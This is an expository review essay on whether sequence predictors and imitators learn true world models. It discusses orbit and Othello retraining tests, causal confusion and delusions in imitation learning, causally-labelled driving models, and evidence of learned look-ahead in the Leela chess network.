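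*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the Manhattan study, proposes a test that goes beyond prediction. The researchers retrain a model that already predicts sequences well, using a small data set for a new task whose correct answers depend only on the true state. The small data set leaves most answers open, so the model's answers depend on how it tends to generalize, which is called its inductive bias. If the model has learned the states, it should generalize based on them.

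Suppose a model has learned routes on a street grid. From the same starting point, "north, east" and "east, north" lead to corner A, while "north, west" and "west, north" lead to corner B. A researcher randomly labels each corner 0 or 1, and each route takes the label of the corner where it ends. The researcher retrains the model on a few labeled routes, has it label the others, and repeats this with many random labelings.

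One measure, respecting state, is how often two routes to the same corner get the same label. The other, distinguishing state, is how often routes to different corners get different labels. The coins for two corners match half the time, so even a perfect model gives different labels only half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On such a scale, four possible models would score as follows:

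| What the model's labels depend on | Same corner, same label | Different corners, different labels | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corner | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing (one label for every route) | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| The exact route | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| The last turn | 50% | 37.5% | 0 | 0.75 |

A model has to do well on both measures, because it can get a perfect score on either one without knowing anything about corners.

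### Orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get because planets move little between observations, but the model's squared error was also about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

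The state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers retrained the model on 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of this state. The retrained model often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in similar states.

They then retrained it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they retrained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the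 five formulas did not include distance.

As a check, the researchers gave the true state to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the method's predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This seems too strong, because all five samples were random draws from one test set, and the same retrained model made all the predictions. The formulas probably differ because no short formula fits those predictions well, so the search returned a different poor fit each time. But if the predictions had closely followed Newton's law, the search should have found it.

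The test also depends on the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from the positions because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a star. The force, however, is proportional to that mass. The simple method received the masses directly. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true force values from every test system in the retraining data, which is enough to work out the effect of the masses there. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses are much easier to infer from the movements. The formula for that model was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, in which the force at least weakens with distance, but the formula is still wrong.

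In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 received the positions of a planet and 10 of its 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their estimates for the other values were poor. The models could certainly have written down Newton's law if asked, so they probably had difficulty recognizing that it applied.

### Whether retraining is a fair test

Retraining changes the model, so it could destroy the knowledge it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated the experiment and trained a linear probe to read the force from a late layer, which left the model unchanged. On 50 test sets from outside the training conditions, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the model's own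 estimates after full retraining. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network had made the force much easier to read.

The researchers also found that the neurons most changed by retraining became less correlated with the planet's speed and its distance from the star, but no less correlated with mass. Internò and colleagues blame the retraining data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the original data included many different stars.

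That could explain the poor results for our solar system, which has only one star, but not the strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after retraining on stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The probe's estimates did not quite follow Newton's law either. Symbolic regression on them gave 1/r² plus a leftover term, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². A probe also can't show whether the model uses the force to predict the next position.

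Retraining can also make a model seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernovas rather badly. Linear probes for the total internal energy reached correlations of only about 0.2, but full retraining reached 0.71, presumably because the network learned much of the new task during retraining.

The probe result suggests that the model contained information about the force, while the retraining result suggests that it did not rely on that information when learning a new task from a few examples. Both can be true because the tests measure different things. The retraining result is probably more important for anyone who hopes to use a predictor for a new purpose.

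### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a transformer and four other types of network trained on 20 million Othello games. They labeled boards by coin toss and tested the models on 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An untrained transformer, which learned only from the small data sets, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by the second measure, training on the games had made the transformer worse at telling boards apart.

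The same training helped a great deal on more natural tasks. When the researchers retrained the transformer to predict which color had more discs on the board, it was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. When the task was to predict whether Black had more discs in the top half or the bottom half, the accuracies were 96.5% and 85.5%. Labeling boards by coin toss probably makes the test unusually hard, because boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels. A network that represents each square separately can learn to count discs fairly easily, but it has no easy way to learn an arbitrary label for each whole board.

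Two Othello boards can differ in several discs and still allow exactly the same moves, and Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping such boards together. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the two boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not. All five types of network showed this gap.

Vafa and colleagues also retrained models to output the whole board. The predicted board often had some discs wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the true board exactly. The models had recovered "enough of" the board, in the researchers' words, to work out the next legal moves.

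In a random game, every legal move is equally likely, so two boards with the same legal moves also have the same probabilities for the next move. Confusing them doesn't increase a model's log loss on that move, though it may increase the loss on later moves if the boards belong to different predictive states.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) measured how this affects training. When a square affects which moves are legal now, the loss on the next move directly pushes the network to represent it. The network learns to represent other squares only indirectly, in two ways. It can use its earlier activations when it predicts later moves, so training adjusts those activations to be useful later. It also uses the same parameters at every move, so what it learns about a square when that square affects the legal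 moves carries over to moves when it doesn't.

Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello model on random games, then repeated the training step by step to estimate how much each kind of signal contributed. For squares that didn't affect the next legal moves, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but both indirect contributions were positive. The total was between 4 and 10 for these squares and between 12 and 19 for squares that did affect the next legal moves (95% intervals, in the same arbitrary units). Linear probes could read both kinds of square, but were better at reading the second kind in every layer. These results help reconcile the retraining results with the earlier probes that read almost the whole board.

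In a model trained on expert games, the corresponding groups would be positions in which experts choose the same moves with the same frequencies. If masters nearly always recapture a queen, training strongly and directly favors detecting that a recapture is available, but only indirectly favors representing the pawns on the other side of the board.

### How much the network has to be told

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed three of the assumptions built into the orbit model. In *From Kepler to Newton*, they argue that the original model failed because of how its developers had set it up.

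Liu and colleagues' first change was to treat space as continuous. They gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and trained it to minimize the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. The original model used 7,000 bins, each starting with its own random list of numbers, so it had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After training, a linear map from these lists to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a model with such a poor map of space cannot compute distances, let alone forces. That is doubtful, because they examined only the network's input, and Internò and colleagues could read the force from a late layer of a similar model.

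The second change made the model more stable. When a model generates an orbit, each small error becomes part of the input for the next step. With continuous coordinates, the errors grew until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions the model read during training, so it learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

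These two changes led to accurate predictions, but not to Newton's account. That took a third change, which was to let the model look back at only two positions. For short time steps, Newtonian motion follows

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where r is now the planet's position relative to the star, Δt is the time step and a is the acceleration, meaning the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. A model that receives the last two positions can calculate them easily, so the acceleration is all it has left to learn.

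Linear probes showed how much the length of this window mattered:

| Positions the model can look back at | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given 100 of a planet's past positions, the model seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue it, as Kepler might have done. Given two, it seems to calculate the force.

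This does not support the claim that good prediction forces a model to learn the law, because the models with longer windows predicted better. Liu and colleagues explain that a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Choosing the window by predictive accuracy alone would therefore have favored Kepler's account. The researchers chose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. They conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model, which they take to include the mechanism behind the data. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post on the work, Liu adds that people can predict the flight of a ball without using Newton's equations, probably by extending a curve.

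Liu and colleagues' version of the problem was also easier, because every planet orbited a star of the same mass. If the masses varied, the model could work out a planet's location and speed from two positions, but it would need at least a third to work out how strongly the star pulls on the planet. They looked for the force with probes, so their results don't show whether the two-position model would pass the retraining test that the original model failed.

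Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, retrained their models to predict forces, using 25 examples per orbit. They kept the bins and next-step prediction, and trained on 100,000 orbits. They scored the predicted directions by their cosine with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The plain model scored 0.34 and the best version scored 0.54. The best version used positions relative to the star and also learned to predict how its own activations for a planet would change from one moment to the next. A cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, which is large given that the correct direction is always straight toward the star. The comparison also uses only one training run of each model.

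The type of network also affected the results in the original study. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, in a simple world with five positions in a line. Both always made legal moves, but the LSTM scored 0.78 for respecting state and 0.92 for distinguishing state, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68.

Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared transformers trained on the same random walks through Manhattan, some with ordinary next-step prediction alone and others that also learned to predict their own next internal state. Every model's top-ranked next turn was legal, but the models trained with the extra objective planned routes better and represented the city more compactly.

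## How an imitator can mistake by-products of expert action for its reasons

Unlike a model that predicts the motion of planets, a model that drives a car affects what it sees next, so it can fail in a way that tests on recorded data do not reveal. Suppose an expert driver brakes for one stretch of 20 time steps in every 200. A model that predicts each action by repeating the driver's previous one is wrong only when the braking starts and when it stops, so it is right 99% of the time. But when the model drives alone, it repeats its own previous action, so if it starts with the car moving and the brake off, it never brakes.

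A model can greatly reduce its log loss by using the previous action. If the driver brakes 10% of the time, a model that predicts a 10% chance of braking at every step has an average loss of 0.47 bits per step. If the driver starts braking after 1 in 180 steps without braking and stops after 1 in 20 steps of braking, a model that predicts these rates from the previous action has a loss of 0.07 bits, about a sixth as much, without any information about the road. If this second model drew its actions at random from its predictions, it would brake about as often and for about as long as the expert, but at moments unrelated to what was in front of the car.

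A model that recognized the driver's reasons could also remove the last 0.07 bits, so training still favors learning those reasons. But most of the possible improvement has already come from copying.

### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two imagined driving models. Model A receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Model B receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is already on.

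In a causal graph of this example, one arrow runs from a pedestrian in the road to the driver's braking, and another from the braking to the light a moment later. The pedestrian is usually still there then, so a third arrow runs from the pedestrian to the driver's continued braking. The light and the continued braking occur together because the pedestrian leads to both. No arrow runs from the light to the braking, so switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

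Researchers call this causal confusion, meaning that the imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. De Haan and colleagues regard worse performance by a model with more information as a telltale sign of the problem. The brake light remains a good predictor of braking while the expert drives. Once Model A takes over, the light depends on A's own braking, so it stays off until A brakes for some other reason.

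De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the video game Pong. One imitator received the ordinary observations, and another also received the expert's previous action, shown in the video games as a small number on the screen. Both predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but the imitator with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it scored fewer points despite having a lower prediction loss.

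Past camera images or positions can reveal the previous action, just as the number did. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two versions of a driving model in the game Grand Theft Auto V, one with the car's recent path as an input and one without. The version with the path predicted held-out driving better (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered 54% as much distance as the other version and averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, though collision counts varied widely.

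As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose testing which inputs matter. They train one network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, so that it can act on any subset of the inputs. To find the best subset, they either ask the expert what to do in situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets, or let the network act with different subsets and compare the total rewards.

On the hopping robot, tens of trial runs removed most of the harm, while a rival method needed about 1,500. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. But asking the expert did not work for the Atari games, and the method needs inputs that separate cleanly into factors, which camera images don't. Whether it uses trial runs or asks the expert, the method also relies on information that the recordings lack.

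In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid both expert queries and trial runs. They record the expert from deliberately varied starting states, then look for any feature of the starting state that is statistically related both to a given input and to the expert's actions soon afterward. If they find none, they hide that input from the imitator. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never hides anything the expert responds to. The method still requires an intervention, because someone has to choose the starting states.

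### Copying the previous action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that many reported cases of causal confusion involve the same by-product, the expert's previous action. They expect a model to copy this action when experts tend to repeat their actions and recent observations reveal the last one. For example, a driver at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green. A model that copies the previous action makes only one mistake on that recording, but if it drives the car, it will never release the brake.

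To measure copying, researchers trained imitators on six simulated robots, giving each imitator the two latest observations. They then trained another network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict this way than the expert's. The squared error for the imitator was about a third of the expert's on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and less than a thirtieth on a humanoid. The more predictable an imitator was compared with its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. Some HalfCheetah imitators never started moving.

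Giving the model only the current observation prevents this kind of copying, but it also removes useful information, such as how fast the car ahead is moving. Wen and colleagues kept the history and trained a second network to recover the previous action from the imitator's activations, while training the imitator to make this difficult. They also gave the second network the expert's next action, so the imitator was not pushed to discard information about the previous action that also helped predict the next one. This method improved performance and required only recorded demonstrations, but the researchers had to know in advance which by-product to remove.

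### When the expert has information the model lacks

In the examples so far, the model could see the reason for the expert's action. But as Pfrommer and colleagues point out, a driver may brake on hearing a horn, which a model with only cameras cannot detect. The hidden danger affects both the driver's action and what happens next, and the action also affects what happens next. Even a perfect predictor should use the brake light here, because it is evidence of a danger the model cannot see. More training data would not stop the model from relying on the light.

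Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe what happens when such a predictor starts to act. Suppose there are two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model's records show only which box the expert opened and what was inside. Every record ends with a prize, so the model correctly learns that

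P(prize | box 1 opened) = P(prize | box 2 opened) = 1

When the model has to choose, it picks each box half the time, as the expert did. Having picked one, it predicts a prize with certainty, although half the time it will find a frog. The hidden location of the prize had an arrow to the expert's choice, but it has none to the model's. The right calculation therefore treats the model's choice as an intervention and averages over both locations:

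P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call this error a delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the hidden fact. The error can also persist after the model sees the results. In another example, an expert chooses among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

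Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss makes it three times less likely, relative to any other arm, that arm 3 is the best. But if the model also treats the pull as an expert's choice, that makes it six times more likely. The net effect is that the odds double with each loss. By Bayes' rule, the probability that arm 3 is the best changes as follows:

| Losses in a row on arm 3 | Model counts its own pulls as evidence | Model counts only the results |
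|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the model counted its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of those it pulled the same bad arm 19 times. When it counted only the results of its pulls, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run.

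The same can happen in text. People who write "the meeting is on Tuesday" usually know when the meeting is. A language model that picks "Tuesday" at random may then continue as though someone who knew had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the model's other observations largely reveal the hidden fact, for example when the user has pasted in the calendar.

A model can learn to avoid delusions, in which it treats its own actions as evidence of a hidden fact, if an expert is available during training. The model acts first, and then the expert, who knows the fact, shows what they would have done. The model is trained with log loss to predict the expert's answer, but the episode continues from the model's own action, so it learns that its actions don't reveal the fact.

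Recordings alone cannot provide this training. If the model opens box 2 but the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording does not show what was in box 2. Another recording in which the expert opened box 2 would not help, because the prize was in a different place that time. Ortega and colleagues write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions", and they stress that recordings remain insufficient even if the data set contains every possible sequence.

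### One framework for both problems

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, combine the two problems in one equation:

aₜ = π(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ

Here aₜ is the recorded action at time t, sₜ is the recorded situation, and π is the expert's way of choosing actions. The term uₜ is what the expert sees but the imitator does not, and eₜ is a disturbance that neither sees. In the causal graph, arrows run from uₜ and eₜ to the action and to later situations.

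In one example, airline staff set ticket prices using their knowledge of seasonal demand, which is missing from the records. Operating costs that the staff don't know about also change the final prices. An ordinary imitator would treat the effects of these costs as part of the staff's strategy.

Shao and colleagues assume that a disturbance stops mattering after k steps, so the history up to k steps ago carries no information about the current disturbance. They therefore look for a policy whose errors average zero given that older history. The policy can still use the full history to estimate the season. In a simulation of ticket pricing, ordinary imitators earned about as little as a random policy, whether or not they used the history, while the new method came closest to the expert. When disturbances lasted 20 steps, the new method did little better than one that ignored the season, because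 history that old contained little information about current demand.

History therefore worsens one problem by letting a model copy the previous action, but it can ease the other by helping the model work out what the expert knew. Shao and colleagues' limit on how far the imitator can fall behind the expert includes a term for what the history cannot reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce that term.

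To fit the brake light example into this framework, they treat the danger that made the driver brake as a hidden disturbance. They acknowledge that the practical problem is different, because the danger is visible in de Haan and colleagues' example. The framework is more useful for the hidden-information problem, because it shows which assumptions would make recordings sufficient. Those assumptions are strong, since the disturbance has to add to the action in a simple way and the value of k cannot generally be confirmed from the data.

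### Learning from experts who experiment

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, has argued that systems trained only on observed data can learn associations but not causes. The main reply is that a recording can include interventions. When a scientist changes one chemical and writes down the result, the record describes an experiment, even though the model trained on that record changed nothing itself.

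In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a model to imitate an expert that ran experiments. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. The expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to choose the best way to raise one of them. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. After training, the imitator ran its own experiments in episodes where the strongest influence on E went through D. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices were closer to the expert's than those of four simpler strategies, including two based on correlations.

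The first half of this behavior is easy to copy because the expert always changes every variable. In a harder version, only five of ten variables mattered, and a cue showed which ones. The imitator learned to experiment on exactly those five, even with combinations it had never seen.

This does not contradict Ortega and colleagues, whose expert already knows where the prize is. Lampinen and colleagues' expert starts without knowing the causal links and discovers them through experiments that the imitator can also see. Similarly, a doctor who orders tests before choosing a treatment leaves much of the reasoning in the record. A model should learn much more about why the treatment was right from recordings of that doctor than from recordings of one who recognizes the illness from the patient's smell.

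Written explanations can help too. Lampinen and colleagues trained imitators on scenes in which the right object had a unique shape, color and texture, so the actions did not reveal which feature mattered. Some imitators also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. When the researchers later put the unique shape, color and texture on different objects, these imitators tended to choose the object with the unique shape. Chinchilla, a language model trained only on next-word prediction, learned a similar task from four examples in its prompt. It could apply the strategy to a feature that had not mattered in any of the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

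Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested a transformer on counterfactual questions, which ask how an observed case would have turned out if one thing had been different. They made 59,049 causal systems of four variables each and trained the transformer on text about them. Some of the text gave noisy results of setting variables to particular values, and some gave worked answers to counterfactual questions. For 1,000 of the systems, the text included those results but no worked answers.

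The transformer still answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.24 for always guessing the average. Linear probes could partly recover the systems' causal links from its activations. In one example, Butkus and Kriegeskorte edited the activations to change one link, and the transformer's predictions became correct for the altered system.

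So next-step prediction can teach a model to use causal relations, at least in small systems. But the transformer had seen worked answers for the other 58,049 systems, so the experiment shows only that it could apply a method of causal reasoning to new systems. It doesn't show whether the transformer could have invented the method from experimental results alone.

### Whether larger driving models avoid the problem

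Larger models and more data should help if the data includes the driver's reason for braking, because a model that only copies what the driver was already doing makes a large error each time the driver starts to brake. Scale should help much less if the data omits the reason. Driving research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the problem has persisted even when the reason is included.

Common tests do not detect this error. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes an earlier planner that had no cameras and used only the car's own motion, its past path and a navigation command. It scored competitively on a benchmark that compared planned paths with recorded ones. A later benchmark, NAVSIM, removed many scenes where continuing at the same speed was nearly good enough, and scored plans in a short simulation. A planner that relied on the car's own motion was no longer competitive on NAVSIM.

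The problem is clearer when a model's actions affect its later inputs. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that models that do well on recorded drives often do much worse under these conditions, and attributes this to causal confusion. Its method trains the planner with signals from the system's perception so that it depends less on the expert's path. The method beat earlier systems on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated traffic situations, but its success rate was only 48.64%.

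Other developers limit what the planner can use. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a system that processes the car's own motion separately from the scene so that the planner relies less on that motion. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) reports that leading imitation methods still tend to use a single camera frame. Developers are discarding potentially useful history, which suggests that larger models and data sets have not removed the problem.

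Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a driving model that learns to write a reason before it plans the car's path. The reasons in earlier data sets were often vague, such as sunny weather, or mentioned events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. Nvidia's labelers first list possible causes using only the two seconds of video before the decision. They then watch the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and write a reason using only causes from their list. People check about a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 produce most of the rest.

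Alpamayo-R1 first learned to imitate the reasons and paths together. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good reasons, actions that matched those reasons, and good paths. Compared with a model trained only on paths, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Performance improved consistently as the model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

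These gains suggest that stated reasons are useful training data. But people or models, not the drivers, inferred those reasons afterward from video and the car's movements, so the labels can't include a horn that only the driver heard. The gains also do not show that the model acts because of the reason it writes.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, looked for evidence of this in five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping its speed. One version also learned to first explain that without its cause, the accident would not have happened. This mostly made the models more cautious. In ordinary videos with no accident, one model chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with the extra reasoning and 25% without it.

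The researchers then removed different things from the frames before a collision. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause of the accident disappeared. The same model, with the extra reasoning, changed 52% of its decisions when the cause disappeared, 55% when an irrelevant object did, and 52% when a patch of background did. Because removing a patch of background was enough to change half the model's decisions, the test could have missed a weak response to the cause. But there was no sign that the explanations had made the model rely on the cause.

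Extra caution can also look like better reasoning on a benchmark. Oh and Lee trained models on an existing driving dataset with and without counterfactual reasoning. The share of planned paths that moved at least 0.3 meters sideways fell from 8.9% without it to 3.1% with it. Most recorded paths in that benchmark are straight, so a model that rarely turns can have a low average error.

Oh and Lee did not test Alpamayo-R1, a more specialized system that might do better. Its rewards favor good reasons and actions that match them, but a model could in principle produce both from the same by-product. If the car is already slowing down, that alone may be enough to predict both the words "yield to the pedestrian" and more braking.

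## Whether predicting a planner's moves teaches planning

An expert may also act because of what the action will lead to. A chess player may give up a knight because doing so forces checkmate on the next move. A model must predict the sacrifice before the checkmate appears in the record. It could work out what follows, as the player did, or recognize a kind of position in which such sacrifices tend to succeed.

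### Signs of look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have looked for an answer inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The network guides the search as it tries out continuations, and the engine plays the move the search visited most often. Leela learned from games it played against itself, not from human games. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network receives a position from one of these games and learns to predict how the search divided its visits among the legal moves. Its errors are penalized with a form of log loss, so the network learns to imitate an expert that is itself a planning program.

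In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied one of these networks with the search switched off. The network had learned from searches that used an earlier network. It picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers, and still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess. Its input is the whole board, so it doesn't have to work out the position from a list of moves. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which lets researchers edit the activations for one square at a time.

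The researchers wanted positions that are hard to play well by rules of thumb. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and those that the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move, and changing that information should affect its choice.

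For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered second board that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered board. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding this one, the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect of 0.55.

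The network also seems to carry information from the later move back to the present one. In one attention head, a single number controls how much information the first move's square receives from the later move's square. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, although the network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each position. Other heads connect squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers identified the heads for the piece that would move next and stopped them from carrying information out of the square where that piece would land. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

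Finally, a probe predicted the player's best move two turns ahead, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random parameters.

Together, these results are good evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show how often the network does this in ordinary games, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require it. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

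### Calculation or long patterns

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a solution, counting both players' moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. Probes predicted the seventh move poorly, though better than from a random network. The attention head that carried information back from the third move also carried it back from the fifth, which suggests a mechanism that works at more than one distance.

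Cruz also found 609 puzzles with two first moves that the network rated about equally good. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network favor the other line. This suggests that the network considers more than one continuation, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

But the results varied greatly with the type of puzzle. The same head mattered much more when the line ended in checkmate, and when the opponent captured on the square where the first move had landed. Cruz accepts that the tests cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned, for example, that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8 with no escape to g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. That pattern already involves the rook's next move. A participant in the online discussion *What is the difference between multi-move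 pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* points out that the network must contain the information about the rook on either account, and that the disagreement is about how it got there. Another sees a continuum, because a pattern could apply only to those exact squares or much more generally.

One critic of the look-ahead account tested Leela's network differently, using 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move each. The network chose the correct first move in slightly more than half. It also estimates the chance of winning, and that estimate should be close to 100% if it has found a forced checkmate. But in problems that ended in checkmate, the estimate averaged only about 40% when the network chose correctly, compared with about 30% when it chose wrongly. Longer checkmates were also no harder for the network than shorter ones, although they would be for a person calculating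 the moves. A member of Jenner's team replied that many of the correct answers were probably lucky, since composed problems are very hard, and that discarding the problems the weaker network solved had been meant to exclude such cases. The researcher also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

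Even when the network looks ahead, it may not use the result to choose its move. Sandmann and colleagues converted the activations from each layer directly into move probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. In 87% the solution gives up material, and in 68% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, which neither captures anything nor gives check.

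Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, although the effects were somewhat smaller. A probe could read the player's next move in the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. Because look-ahead was still working, Sandmann and colleagues examined the later layers and found that they increasingly favored safe moves. When they edited activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

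They conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the solutions. That is probably part of the explanation, but on a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Sacrifices are common in puzzles, so making a network readier to take risks should help there even without look-ahead. In ordinary play, the last layer is very useful. In Sandmann and colleagues' tournament, the network was rated 2268 with that layer and 1670 without it.

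When the researchers ran Leela's search on the puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. A model that predicted the search perfectly would therefore have solved them, so the training target does not explain the failure. But positions like these probably never came up in training, so a preference for safety that improved predictions in the self-play games could carry over to the puzzles without increasing the training loss.

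### Replacing search with stored judgment

A planner's judgments can be easier to learn from than its moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in the positions from 10 million Lichess games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move. They trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the transformer on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance, without examining the opponent's replies.

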